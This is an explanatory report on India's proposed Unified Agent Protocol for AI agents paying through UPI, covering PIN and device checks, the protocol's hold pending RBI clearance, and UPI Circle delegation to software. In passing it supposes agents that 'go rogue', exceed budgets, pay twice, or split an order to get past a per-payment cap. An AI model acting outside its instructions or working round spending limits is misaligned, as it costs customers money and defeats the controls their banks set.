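# India's Unified Agent Protocol for payments by AI agents

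## How a UPI payment works and why AI agents do not fit it

The Unified Agent Protocol (UAP) is a proposed standard that would let AI agents pay through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's main instant payment system. An AI agent here means software that carries out a multi-step task, such as choosing and buying goods, with little human involvement. The protocol's developer, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), put the launch on hold in September 2026 while it waits for clearance from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

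UPI moves money between bank accounts within seconds, through many competing phone apps. A customer of one bank can use an app from a second bank, or from a technology company, to pay a shop that banks with a third. NPCI started it in April 2016 as a pilot with 21 banks, according to NPCI's *Product Booklet*. By October 2026 the system had 758 banks.

In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion, a fifth more payments than a year earlier. The total was slightly below October's record of 25.47 billion because November is a day shorter, but the daily average rose to about 824 million. These NPCI figures are reported in Business Standard's *UPI volume grows 21% in November, value rises 18%* (2026). Most of the payments are small. Mint's *UPI transactions rise 21% to 24.72 billion in November* (2026) puts the average at about ₹1,260 and cites RBI data in which UPI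 made up 86.7% of all payments in India by number in the first half of 2026 but only 9.6% by value. In June 2026, 63.5% of UPI payments went to merchants, according to Kawale (2026), in *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*. The payments industry expects small, frequent purchases from shops to be the first that people hand to agents. If agents took over one UPI payment in a thousand, they would make more than 800,000 payments a day.

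### Who runs what

According to NPCI's *about us* page, it is a "Not for Profit" company under what is now Section 8 of the Companies Act 2013, and it began as an initiative of the RBI and the Indian Banks' Association. NPCI's *Equity Shareholding Pattern as on 1st April 2025* (2025) lists 65 shareholders, most of them banks, and none holds more than 9.15%. Neither the government nor the RBI is a shareholder, but eleven of the banks are state-owned and together hold about 56%, so the state indirectly has a majority. A few payment companies, including PhonePe, Amazon Pay and Pine Labs, hold less than 0.5% each.

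Whether all this makes NPCI a public body in law is disputed. The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* argues that NPCI is a "public authority" under India's Right to Information Act, and that the Central Information Commission skipped crucial legal issues in its order on the question.

The RBI regulates NPCI. The Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007 gives it the power to authorise, regulate and supervise payment systems and their operators, and it has exercised that power through a Payments Regulatory Board since May 2025, as the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026) explains. NPCI sets the rules for UPI participants and decides who may join, within the RBI's rules.

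On the payer's side, a UPI payment involves an issuer bank and a PSP ("payment service provider") bank, and one bank can play both roles. The issuer bank holds the payer's account and debits it. The PSP bank connects a UPI app to the system. A technology company with a UPI app cannot connect to UPI directly and must go through a PSP bank, which NPCI makes responsible for authenticating customers when they register, having the app audited and handling complaints. Two apps, Google Pay and PhonePe, account for around three-quarters of monthly payments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, a Reuters report from September 2026. Merchants join through their own banks, which give them a UPI address and an account to receive money in.

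### One ₹500 grocery payment

An early edition of NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines* describes most of the steps in a UPI payment. Its transaction limits are old, so only the sequence of steps matters here. The message names come from Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface-UPI*, a manual for banks' payment software.

Before any payment, the customer must register with a UPI app. During registration, the app automatically sends an encrypted text message from the phone to the PSP bank. This binds the mobile number to that handset, and NPCI calls the resulting identifier the device fingerprint. The customer also links a bank account to a UPI ID (an address of the form name@psp) and sets a four- or six-digit PIN, which only the issuer bank can validate.

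Now suppose this customer buys ₹500 of groceries in a shop's app.

1. At checkout the customer picks UPI. The phone shows the UPI apps on it, the customer chooses one, and it opens with the shop's details and the amount already in place.
2. The customer checks these and types the PIN. The PIN screen belongs to a small library of NPCI code that the app has to include. The library encrypts the PIN as the customer enters it.
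3. The PSP bank checks the device fingerprint, to confirm that the request comes from the registered phone. It then sends NPCI a payment request (ReqPay) with the encrypted PIN inside.
4. NPCI asks the shop's PSP bank which account stands behind the shop's UPI ID (ReqAuthDetails).
5. NPCI decrypts the PIN, encrypts it again with a key that only the issuer bank can undo, and sends that bank a debit request. The bank decrypts the PIN inside a dedicated security device, validates it, and takes ₹500 from the account.
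6. NPCI sends a credit request to the shop's bank, which adds ₹500 to the shop's account.
7. NPCI reports the outcome to the PSP banks, and the customer and the shop get their notifications.

If a bank does not answer in time, NPCI treats the payment as declined and the banks reverse any debit. Otherwise, the shop has its money at step 6, and the banks settle what they owe each other later, in batches, across their accounts at the RBI.

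No one in this chain has all the information about a payment. The shop knows what is in the basket and that someone has paid for it, but NPCI's rules prevent it from seeing the account details or the PIN. The PSP bank verifies the phone and leaves checking the PIN to the issuer bank. NPCI handles the addresses and the amount but has no information about the goods, so it cannot distinguish ₹500 of rice from ₹500 of batteries bought at the same shop.

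A shop can also start a payment by sending a "collect request" for ₹500 to the customer's app. The guidelines treat unwanted requests of this kind as a risk and address it with the same PIN screen, so no money is debited until the payer enters the authentication details.

### The RBI's rule on two factors

UPI meets a general RBI norm for digital payments by checking the phone and the PIN. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) set out the current version in its Authentication mechanisms for digital payment transactions Directions, issued on 25 September 2025. Banks and payment companies had to comply by 1 April 2026.

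Every domestic digital payment needs at least two distinct factors of authentication, unless the RBI has exempted it. A factor is something the customer has (a phone, a card), knows (a PIN, a password) or is (a fingerprint). Unless a physical card is present at the point of sale, at least one factor must be dynamic. The RBI defines this to mean that the proof sent with the payment is unique to that payment, as a one-time code is. The factors must also be independent enough that stealing one does not weaken the other.

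The dynamic factor already prevents an agent from reusing the proof from Monday's order for a payment on Thursday.

The directions list six exemptions from the two-factor requirement:

- small-value contactless card payments
- recurring payments, other than the first, under an e-mandate
- certain prepaid instruments, such as gift cards and those for public transport
- road tolls that drivers pay through a tag on the windscreen
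- small-value offline payments
- travel bookings on commercial or corporate cards

Software that shops for someone is not currently on the list, but the RBI can change the list at any time.

The exemption for recurring payments comes closest to fitting an agent. A mandate is a user's advance permission for later payments, with conditions such as amount, payee and duration, and it already lets a streaming service collect its monthly fee with nobody present. In *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, the policy analyst Era Sakhuja explains why an agent is different, using the example of one told to restock household goods when they run low, spend at most ₹3,000 a week, prefer certain brands and buy from the cheapest reliable seller. Unlike a subscriber, who has approved a known charge from a known company, the agent's user has approved a purpose and left the software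 to decide when to buy, from whom and for how much. Calling this a recurring payment seems a stretch, although a narrow version with one grocer and one weekly cap would come fairly close.

Banks have their own reason not to interpret the directions loosely. If a customer loses money through a payment that did not comply with them, the issuer has to compensate the customer in full.

### Where an agent gets stuck

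Suppose the customer asks an agent to place the same ₹500 order. The agent can compare prices, fill the basket, go to the checkout and select UPI. None of these steps involves the payment system.

An agent running on the customer's phone gets as far as step 2 and stops at the PIN screen. NPCI says the PIN has to be "physically keyed in by the user", and without it the payment fails. An agent running on a company's server is not on the registered phone, so even if it had the PIN, it would fail the PSP bank's check of the device fingerprint at step 3. In both cases the agent can prepare the purchase, but the customer has to finish it. That may be useful, but it is still an ordinary UPI payment. The protocol is for agentic payments, which the agent starts without the user approving that particular payment.

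The PIN is no longer the only possible second factor. *UPI sees mild November dip to 20.47 bn transactions worth ₹26.32 trn* (Jacob, 2025) quotes the head of the payments company Cashfree on the launch of biometric authentication on UPI. This changes little for an agent, since a fingerprint is even harder to separate from the customer than a PIN.

A customer could get around this by telling the agent the PIN, but that is arguably worse than the agent being blocked. If an agent on the phone managed to enter the PIN, the PSP bank would find the right handset and the issuer bank the right PIN, and neither would have any sign that software had acted in the customer's place. Sharing the PIN doesn't restrict the agent to buying groceries or spending up to ₹500, so it could pay anyone, up to whatever limit applies to the account. The two factors show that somebody has the phone and knows the PIN,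 which shows that the customer meant to make the payment only if the customer is holding the phone.

The early guidelines allow one exception to the use of NPCI's PIN screen. If the issuer bank is also the PSP bank, it may debit its customer first and send NPCI a "pre-approved" payment, and it may choose how to authorise such payments. So a bank could in principle build an agent into its own app without using NPCI's PIN screen. It would still have to satisfy the RBI's two-factor requirement, and the exception would not cover the large majority of payments, which start in Google Pay or PhonePe.

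### What an agent adds to the problem

In an ordinary payment, the system uses the phone and PIN to establish who the user is. According to Kawale, when an agent pays, it must also be established whether the agent is legitimate, what it is authorized to do, and who is accountable if it exceeds that authority.

Proving the customer's identity is slightly harder with an agent. In the ₹500 purchase, the customer proves who they are when they pay. With an agent, they have to do this earlier, when they set it up, and that proof has to be linked to a purchase three weeks later.

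UPI already has ways to check that some participants are legitimate. According to Oracle's manual, NPCI keeps lists of the PSPs and of the banks that hold accounts, and a shared list of verified addresses for well-known merchants, so that an impostor cannot pose as the railways or an insurance company. Apps and banks routinely consult these lists. The manual describes no such list for the software that starts a payment. Until now there was little need for one, because that software was a UPI app for which a PSP bank had already taken responsibility. But a shopping agent might come from a merchant, a payment app, an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or an open platform where anyone can build one.

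In the grocery example, the customer's permission covers one payee and one amount, and the payment request contains both. An agent's permission covers a range of possible purchases. A payment system can enforce some limits on that range, such as a cap per purchase or a list of approved shops, but NPCI cannot enforce limits on the goods because it does not see what is bought. Kawale's sources expect this to stay the same under the new protocol, with NPCI confirming that a trusted agent made the request but not learning what it bought. An agent that ordered the wrong brand within budget would pass every check. For the limits that a payment system can enforce, the Reuters report's sources expect the protocol to draw on two existing features, UPI Circle, which lets an account holder delegate payments, and Reserve Pay, which sets money aside for several later debits.

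It is also unclear who is responsible when an agent makes a payment it shouldn't. Sakhuja imagines an agent that pays twice, or that exceeds a weekly budget because it read two instructions separately. She points out that a registry of agents could show which agent acted, but would not settle whether the bank, the AI provider, the merchant, the payment app or the customer should bear the loss. NPCI's published list of roles assigns duties to NPCI, PSP banks and the companies behind UPI apps. It has no entry for a company that makes an agent but has none of these roles.

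## What has been reported about the protocol, and where it stands

NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, had raised some of these questions before anyone reported a protocol. On 29 May 2026 he told an audience at Mumbai Tech Week that India needed a regulatory framework for agents and could then introduce uses for them in an orderly way. He said the framework would have to settle how large a payment could be, when the user would give the agent a further instruction, and how to record whether a person authorised the payment, consented to it or was not involved (Business Standard, 2026). He also wanted the country to allow some experiments. Business Standard's examples of NPCI's work on agents at the time were communication between its agents and banks' agents, and a small language model that answers customers' questions about UPI, with no payments standard among them.

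### The first reports, July to early September

Kawale first reported the protocol on 8 July, citing four anonymous sources. NPCI had not answered an email Business Standard sent on 2 July. The sources said NPCI was developing the standard in consultation with the industry, and it would probably need the RBI's approval before launch. One of them described a central repository of information about agents, which would itself have to be regulated. This seems to be an early description of the agent registry that Reuters reported two months later.

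Another of Kawale's sources said the protocol would ensure that an agent was following its instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, in the same report, that NPCI will not see what an agent buys, and nobody has explained how both could be true. The source may have meant only instructions about money, or someone who does see the purchase, such as the merchant or the agent's maker, might check it and vouch for the result.

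*Will AI be making UPI payments for you now?*, a follow-up explainer by Raj in Business Standard, sketches a possible sequence. The user gives an instruction, the agent chooses an option and generates a payment request, and the protocol checks that the agent is registered and authorised. The request then goes through UPI. Finally, the user approves the payment, unless it falls within limits approved in advance, in which case it completes automatically. Raj notes that few details were available, so this sequence is a journalist's illustration and not NPCI's design.

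On 1 September Reuters published its own report, citing three unnamed sources. It focused on small automatic payments that need no individual approval. According to the text in Deccan Chronicle, merchants would be able to connect directly to NPCI's infrastructure and let customers set rules for when and how much an agent pays. NPCI also planned a liability framework, but the sources gave no details about it. Agents might later be used to buy something when it goes on sale or to invest when a price crosses a threshold. NPCI did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

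The three sources expected NPCI to unveil the protocol the following week at the Global Fintech Fest, an annual industry conference in Mumbai. Kanchwala pointed out in *India May Soon Let AI Agents Make UPI Payments Without Manual Approval* that NPCI had still not formally confirmed the proposal.

### The hold

NPCI co-organised the festival, which ran from 8 to 11 September, and had scheduled the launch for Thursday 10 September. Late on Wednesday, the payments technology industry learned that the launch would not go ahead.

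Business Standard reported this on 11 September, citing five unnamed people. The immediate reason was that the RBI had not cleared the protocol. Two of the five expected NPCI to work through the outstanding concerns over the next few months before seeking approval "again". NPCI did not answer the newspaper's request for comment.

That last word suggests that NPCI had already applied once. The published accounts don't make clear whether the RBI had refused, asked for changes or simply not replied by Wednesday evening. A refusal would be much worse for the protocol than a late reply.

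The reported concerns were:

- protecting users
- working out the actual risks and liabilities when agents "go rogue", meaning roughly that they act outside their instructions
- standards for governing this kind of technology

Business Standard does not attribute the list to the RBI, so it is unclear whether the concerns came from the regulator, NPCI or both. One of the five people also wanted enforceable industry guidelines, because the existing ones assume that a human starts and authorises each payment. No one reported a technical fault in the protocol, but too little has been published to conclude that there was none.

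None of the concerns was new in September. In May, Asbe had spoken about limiting amounts and recording consent. In July, one of Kawale's sources had described controlling a rogue machine as the main unsolved problem, and said that all parties would need the information to review what went wrong. NPCI probably prepared the launch while some of these matters were still open, hoping for clearance in time.

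### What NPCI and the RBI said in public that week

The closest thing to official confirmation came on 10 September, the day of the cancelled launch, when NPCI's chairman, Ajay Kumar Choudhary, said at the festival that the organisation was examining protocols to identify and authorise AI agents within UPI. "Examining" is a cautious word for a standard that NPCI had planned to launch that day, but The New Indian Express paraphrases the remark, so the word may not be his. The remark does not confirm any of the features that the unnamed sources described.

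Reuters published a second report the same day, on NPCI's plan for a national registry to identify, screen and verify agents. NDTV Profit's summary attributes the plan to unnamed sources. The registry would first cover agents that pay through UPI and later extend to card payments, bill payments and other methods. The summary describes NPCI as preparing to introduce agentic payments and does not mention the hold, so readers could easily have thought the launch was imminent.

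The RBI's leaders also spoke at the festival. *India eyes AI for next finance leap after digital payments revolution*, a Bloomberg preview by Nayak and Shukla, had raised expectations that they would explain how the central bank meant to encourage innovation while making sure safeguards kept up. Deputy governor Rohit Jain addressed this on 9 September, arguing that rules written too early may not fit the technology, while rules written too late may arrive when it is already deeply embedded. According to The Tribune's *RBI flags speed, concentration, opacity as key risks* (2026), he also wanted institutions to be able to catch errors and intervene before they grow, since automated systems act faster than people can respond. Jain was talking about automated finance in general, and The Tribune does not connect his speech with the protocol, though an agent that places the same order every few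 seconds would be an obvious example of such an error.

The RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, did not mention agentic payments in his keynote on 10 September. The protocol's launch had been cancelled the night before, but the omission is not clear evidence of the RBI's view of it, because the speech, published as Malhotra (2026), *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*, surveys the whole fintech industry. Malhotra cautioned firms against growing first and asking for forgiveness later. He also said that the RBI regulates lightly where an innovation is new and its risks are contained, and he recommended the RBI's sandbox, a scheme for testing products on real customers under supervision. These passages could be read as signs of opposition or support, but neither is about the protocol. Malhotra added that the RBI is working on a framework for governing AI across the financial sector, which could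 eventually affect agents that pay, but he gave no date for it.

*NPCI launches tap-to-pay, unified UPI services window* (Kayastha, 2026) reports that Malhotra also launched two new UPI features for NPCI that day. My UPI is a customer support platform that uses AI. Tap & Pay lets people pay at a shop terminal by tapping an unlocked phone, with no PIN for payments of up to ₹5,000. So the RBI accepts some UPI payments without a PIN. But someone who taps an unlocked phone is present and means to pay that shop, whereas an agent may make a payment while its user is asleep.

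On 9 September, NPCI also launched two products whose descriptions are easy to confuse with the protocol's, though neither was launched as a way for a shopping agent to pay. *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (Goel, 2026) describes AiNxt as a set of tools for building AI agents, and AtOM ("Agentic Orchestration & Messaging") as a system that helps banks and payment companies test and certify changes to UPI. AtOM's agents communicate with each other and its first use is on UPI, but it automates the work behind the payment system.

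### The reported features and their sources

NPCI has published no specification, so almost everything known about the design comes from unnamed sources. In the table, "on the record" means a named official said it in public.

| Reported feature | Source | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPCI is looking for a way to identify and authorise agents on UPI | Choudhary, in The New Indian Express | On the record |
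| The underlying UPI rails stay as they are | Kawale; Business Standard | Unnamed sources |
| One common standard works across apps and agents | Kawale | Unnamed sources |
| A registry holds details of vetted agents | Kawale; Reuters, in NDTV Profit | Unnamed sources |
| NPCI does not see what an agent buys | Kawale | Unnamed sources |
| NPCI keeps logs of agents' payments | Kawale | Unnamed sources |
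| Small payments need no separate approval | Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources |
| The design draws on UPI Circle | Kawale; Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources |
| The design draws on Reserve Pay | Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources |
| Spending limits apply | Kawale; Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources; amounts unknown |
| Groceries and similar small purchases come first | Kawale; Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources |
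| A liability framework is part of the plan | Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle | Unnamed sources; terms unknown |
| Technical specification | None | Unknown |
| New launch date | None | Unknown |

The four people cited in July, the three on 1 September and the five on 11 September cannot be counted as twelve independent sources, because Ajinkya Kawale wrote both Business Standard reports and may have gone back to the same people. The September report also repeats the July description of the protocol nearly word for word, including the claim about the rails, so it does not add new confirmation of that description. Much of the other coverage relies on these two news organisations.

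Reuters did its own reporting, however, and its sources agree with Kawale's on UPI Circle, spending limits, some form of audit trail and groceries as an early use. These claims are therefore firmer than, for example, the claim that NPCI would not see purchases, which only Kawale's sources mention. The Reuters sources also knew about the planned launch at the festival, which suggests that they were close to the project. But NPCI could since have changed the design they described, because the concerns behind the hold might well require it.

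The claim that the rails will not change presumably refers to the debit and credit between banks, which can stay the same whoever starts the payment. The PIN and device checks that stop an agent today must change in some way. This reading fits Raj's description of the protocol as a layer on top of UPI that does its checking before the payment is processed.

One of Kawale's sources said NPCI would use the logs only to verify that a trusted agent had made a payment. If NPCI doesn't know what was in the basket, its log could help show that a certain agent paid a certain grocer ₹900 on Tuesday, but not whether the customer had asked for those groceries. Checking that would require records from the agent or the merchant.

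Nobody has reported a spending limit for the protocol itself, whether per payment, per day or per agent. The only figure in the reports, ₹10,000 for up to 90 days, is the cap that banks currently apply to money blocked through Reserve Pay. The Reuters sources said that both the amount and the period might be revisited for agents. Rising Kashmir's *The Autopilot Paradox*, an opinion column written after the hold, also notes that no spending limits had appeared.

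Industry executives disagree about which purchases people will automate first. In July an unnamed senior executive at a payments firm expected daily groceries and dairy products to be among them. Executives discussing agentic payments in general gave other answers at a conference in late October, as reported by Lukka (2026) in *BFSI Summit*. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, expected bills and subscription renewals to come first, because they carry little risk and people find them a nuisance. Pramod Mulani of the payments company Juspay thought travel was an early opportunity, since planning a journey involves so many choices. The limits that NPCI and the RBI eventually choose may decide which purchases come first, since a cap of a few thousand rupees would allow milk and electricity bills but exclude many flights.

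### One protocol with two names

The NPCI project has appeared under three names, all of which fit the abbreviation UAP. Business Standard in July and Reuters on 1 September called it the "Unified Agent Protocol". From 10 September, news reports usually called it the "Unified Agentic Protocol". "Unified Agents Protocol" also appears occasionally. Kawale has used the first two names, and NPCI has not published a document that settles the official one.

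The RuPay Agentic Protocol is a different project from the Unified Agent Protocol. Business Standard describes it as NPCI's framework for agents that pay through RuPay, India's domestic card network.

### Status in early December 2026

The protocol has not launched. The most recent report on it, *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026), from 24 November, says that NPCI is still building the standard and gives no launch date. Nearly three months have passed since the hold, so the "next few months" that Business Standard's sources mentioned are not over. No report says that the RBI has cleared the protocol or that NPCI has applied again.

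At the October conference, Mulani said that standards for agentic payments could emerge within 12 to 18 months, or between late 2027 and spring 2028. He was speaking about such standards generally, and NPCI could be faster. Rishi Chhabra, who runs Visa's business in India, expected humans to remain part of the payment process for now, particularly for authentication. If he is right, the first agents on UPI may still have to ask users to approve payments that the Reuters sources expected to go through automatically.

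Some companies are not waiting for the protocol. The payments company Cashfree, which holds an RBI licence for prepaid products, offers the wallet described in Kawale's November report. Users load the wallet through UPI, a card or net banking and set a budget. Their agents can then spend from the balance without seeing any bank details, but for now only to pay bills.

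## Delegating payments to software through UPI Circle

Cashfree's wallet avoids the PIN by keeping the agent's money outside the bank account. UPI Circle leaves the money in the account and lets someone other than the account holder spend it. NPCI built it for families and employers in 2024 and extended it to devices and software in October 2025, so UPI's rules already allow an agent to pay within a monthly allowance.

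### Delegation between people

Shaktikanta Das, then RBI governor, launched UPI Circle on 28 August 2024, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). NPCI's *UPI Circle Overview* explains that about 6% of UPI users make a large number of payments, mainly because they also pay on behalf of others. Its examples include a student living on a parent's money, a maid who shops for the household and drivers who buy petrol for a car rental firm.

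The account holder is the "primary user", and the person who pays from the account is the "secondary user", who doesn't need a bank account. NPCI's *Introduction of "UPI Circle"* (2024), the circular numbered 201, provides for two kinds of delegation:

- Under partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the primary user completes it with the UPI PIN. The ordinary UPI limits apply.
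- Under full delegation, the secondary user completes the payment alone, up to ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month. The primary user can choose a lower monthly limit.

In both cases the secondary user can spend no more than ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours. A primary user can have up to five secondary users, and each secondary user can accept delegation from only one primary user.

Partial delegation would be of little use to a shopping agent, because the customer would still have to enter a PIN for every order. Only full delegation lets the agent pay on its own.

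Several of the safeguards are designed for a human secondary user. The circular requires a passcode, fingerprint or face scan on every secondary user's app. The primary user must pick the secondary user's number from the phone's contact list and can't type it in, presumably to stop a stranger from dictating one over a call. According to the law firm AMLEGALS, a later addendum on full delegation also requires the primary user to declare that the secondary user is a relative or an employee of the household or small business, and the issuer bank to verify that person's name, mobile number and identity document. AMLEGALS argues that these requirements lay a foundation for payments by AI. The idea of a traceable delegate may carry over, but software has no identity document for a bank to verify.

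Full delegation took a long time to reach some users. BHIM, the payment app run by an NPCI subsidiary, added it only on 25 November 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *BHIM introduces UPI Circle full delegation for controlled payments* (2025). By then, NPCI had opened full delegation to software.

### The extension to devices and software

NPCI issued circular 201-B on 8 October 2025. The RBI launched "IoT Payments with UPI" the same day, according to Business Today's *RBI rolls out AI-based UPI HELP, IoT payments, new credit features* (2025). IoT stands for "Internet of Things", meaning connected objects such as cars, watches and televisions. Most of the launch examples involved these objects, including a car that pays for its own charging.

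The circular also covers software that isn't tied to a physical device. The law firm Khaitan & Co summarises it as applying to "devices and software" and calls it a foundation for agentic payments. *UPI on Internet of Things*, a summary by the lawyer Namrata Dubey, uses the term "software profiles" and reports NPCI's clarification that these include AI-based profiles. That month, NPCI demonstrated a pilot in which people ordered goods through AI platforms such as Google's Gemini. FF News' *NPCI Showcases Live Demonstration of Agentic AI-based IoT Payments with UPI* (2025) attributes the feature to chatbots and agents that the user has authorised. The circular therefore seems to cover AI agents, even though NPCI's overview of UPI Circle defines a secondary user as "an individual".

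According to Khaitan & Co, the PSP bank on the software's side must record a user profile ID, and the mobile number on the profile must match the one used for UPI Circle. A profile therefore appears to be the customer's account with a service, such as a login to a shopping assistant, rather than the agent itself. If three agents used the same login, the banks presumably could not tell from the profile ID which of them had paid.

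Dubey adds that PSP banks may enable only "paid software profiles". She does not explain the term, but it probably means paid subscriptions, which would exclude people who use the free version of a chatbot. Khaitan & Co do not mention this condition.

Customers can link only devices and software that NPCI has approved. NPCI had not published a list when Khaitan & Co wrote in 2025, and in 2026 Dubey still found it unclear which types would qualify and what tests they would have to pass. Access starts with a limited group of users, and NPCI is to tell its members when they can widen it.

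### Linking an agent to an account

The primary PSP bank supports the customer's usual UPI app. The secondary PSP bank connects the device or agent to UPI, but must first investigate the software and evaluate its security. An AI company that wants its agent to pay this way therefore needs a bank willing to vouch for the agent's security.

The UPI app Paytm lists the steps for linking a device in its guide *All UPI Circle Transaction Limits*. For a shopping agent with its own app, the steps would be roughly as follows.

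1. The customer opens the agent's app, chooses to enable UPI and enters the mobile number registered with their usual UPI app.
2. A one-time code arrives on the customer's phone, and the customer types it into the agent's app.
3. The agent's app displays a QR code, which the customer scans with the UPI app.
4. The UPI app shows the type and ID of whatever is asking to be linked. The customer checks these, consents and sets a spending limit.
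5. The customer confirms with the UPI PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan.

A customer who links an agent gives spending power to their own profile on another service, rather than to another person with a separate phone and identity document, as when a parent delegates to a daughter. That may be why neither summary of the circular mentions an identity document for software. The secondary PSP bank has to capture the device or profile ID at this stage instead.

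Both summaries also report that the two devices must be physically close during linking. This is straightforward with a television, and the QR code in Paytm's steps seems to ensure it, since the phone has to scan the television's screen. The rule's meaning is much less clear for an agent on a company's server. If the customer opens the agent's web page on a laptop and scans the code there, the scan shows that the phone is near the laptop, but not where the agent is. The rule is even harder to apply to an agent in an app on the same phone, because a phone cannot point its camera at its own screen. Neither Khaitan & Co nor Dubey explains how the rule applies in these cases.

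The rule still has some value for software because it makes it harder for a stranger to link an agent remotely. But a stranger could send a picture of the QR code, and the customer's main protection would then be reading the details in step 4 before entering the PIN.

Banks store a full delegation as a mandate. Oracle's *1.1.8.2 UPI Circle (Full Delegation) APIs*, a chapter of its manual for banks, describes the messages for delegation to a person. The messages for delegation to software are probably similar, since circular 201-B extends the same scheme and an unnamed source in Business Standard's *Smart devices to be next bastion for UPI with IoT-ready payment system* expected each device to get its own UPI ID, as a person does.

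The primary PSP bank gives the mandate a unique number and sends it through NPCI to the issuer bank. The issuer bank checks that the amount is no higher than the monthly maximum, then digitally signs the mandate and returns it without blocking any money. The primary PSP bank keeps the signed mandate, while the secondary PSP bank receives the details without the signature. In a second round of messages, the secondary user accepts or declines the link, and the primary PSP bank cancels the mandate if the user declines.

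### How the agent's payment goes through

Suppose the agent now orders groceries. In Oracle's sequence, with the additional check for devices from circular 201-B, the payment works like this:

1. The agent's app sends the shop's UPI address to the secondary PSP bank, which validates it through NPCI (ReqValAdd).
2. The secondary PSP bank checks the amount against the limit per payment and the monthly total against the mandate. It then asks the primary PSP bank, through NPCI, to authorise the payment (ReqDelegateAuth).
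3. The primary PSP bank checks that the mandate is active and tests the limits again. If the payment breaks one, the bank rejects it.
4. If everything is in order, the primary PSP bank creates the payment request (ReqPay) and attaches the signature from the mandate.
5. NPCI asks the issuer bank for the debit. The issuer bank checks the mandate and both limits a third time. For a device or software profile, Khaitan & Co report, it must also validate the device ID and the user ID before it takes any money from the account.
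6. The shop's bank credits the shop, and NPCI confirms the payment to both PSP banks.

This removes both obstacles that stop an agent from making an ordinary UPI payment. The agent doesn't need the PIN, because the signature from the mandate appears to replace it. The agent also doesn't need to be on the registered phone, because the payment request comes from the customer's own PSP bank. Since the secondary PSP bank never receives the signature, which the issuer bank requires, a break-in on the agent's side would not by itself expose it. The thief could still request payments in the agent's name, up to the limits.

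If the mandate is no longer active in step 3, the primary PSP bank asks the customer to approve the payment, as under partial delegation. If the same holds for software, an agent whose mandate has ended could keep triggering approval requests on the customer's phone until the customer also removes the link.

It is not entirely clear how this satisfies the RBI's two-factor requirement. A human secondary user has a phone and a passcode, which could count as two factors. Software has an ID, and Dubey reports that the issuer bank must also verify "authorisation credentials", but doesn't specify what they are. The exemption for recurring payments might apply to the agent's payments instead, because the delegation is a mandate that the customer authenticated at the start. The RBI launched the feature publicly, so it presumably accepts one of these readings, at least for the pilot.

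### An agent's first month

A device or software profile has the same limits as a person: ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 a month and ₹5,000 in total during the first 24 hours. Dubey gives the same figures as Khaitan & Co did in 2025, so NPCI had apparently not changed them by early 2026. The monthly limit covers about twelve average UPI payments.

An agent can pay only merchants in India. It could not repay a friend, buy from a foreign website, or pay a tutor who takes fees on a personal UPI ID. A fraudster would therefore need a merchant account to take money directly from the agent.

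For example, a customer might link a grocery agent on the first of the month and set the limit at the full ₹15,000.

| Day | Agent tries to pay | Result | Month's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, an hour after linking | ₹3,200 | Goes through | ₹3,200 |
| 1, that evening | ₹2,400 | Fails: the first 24 hours would total ₹5,600 | ₹3,200 |
| 3 | ₹2,400 | Goes through | ₹5,600 |
| 10 | ₹4,800 | Goes through | ₹10,400 |
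| 17 | ₹5,600 | Fails: over ₹5,000 in one payment | ₹10,400 |
| 17, first half of the same order | ₹2,800 | Goes through | ₹13,200 |
| 17, second half | ₹2,800 | Fails: the month would total ₹16,000 | ₹13,200 |

On the first evening, the agent can spend only ₹1,800 more, so the order for ₹2,400 fails even though it is well below the per-payment limit. The same order succeeds two days later.

On day 17 an order exceeds the limit per payment, so the agent splits it in two. The monthly limit blocks the second half, leaving the customer with half an order and ₹1,800 of unused allowance. The customer could pay for the rest with the PIN as usual. Nothing in the published summaries forbids splitting an order, and both halves would have gone through if the customer had spent a little less earlier in the month. The limit per payment therefore doesn't reliably cap the price of a purchase.

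Neither summary mentions a daily limit after the first 24 hours, so in later months the agent could spend the whole ₹15,000 in three payments on one day. They do not specify whether a "month" is a calendar month. If it is, an agent linked on the 25th could spend ₹15,000 within two days and another ₹15,000 on the 1st, a total of ₹30,000 in about a week.

A monthly limit is also too coarse for some instructions. Sakhuja imagines a customer who allows an agent ₹3,000 a week for household goods. In a month with five shopping days, the agent would need ₹15,000, which just fits within the limit. But UPI Circle would enforce only the monthly limit, so the agent could spend all ₹15,000 in the first week and every payment would pass the banks' checks. Only the agent's own software could keep it to the weekly budget.

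### Five agents on one account

A customer can link up to five devices or software profiles. At ₹15,000 each, all five could spend ₹75,000 a month, and ₹25,000 in the first 24 hours if the customer linked them all at once. Neither Khaitan & Co nor Dubey mentions an overall cap across devices. The account's balance or any general limit the bank sets on the account could still stop the spending earlier.

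It is also unclear whether the five devices count towards circular 201's limit of five people. If NPCI counts them separately, an account could have ten delegates with a combined allowance of ₹150,000 a month. A customer who tries several shopping agents and forgets about them could end up with a much larger total allowance than they intended.

Two rules reduce this risk. A user can accept delegation for a given device from only one primary UPI app, so the same agent cannot collect a second ₹15,000 through another app. Delegation also ends automatically after a device or profile has been inactive for six months, Dubey reports, though a forgotten agent that still buys milk every week would not count as inactive. Members can also withdraw delegation immediately if they suspect tampering.

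UPI apps must let customers change limits, remove devices and see the history of delegated payments. NPCI's *UPI Circle FAQs* adds that the primary user can revoke permission at any time.

### What the protocol would have to add

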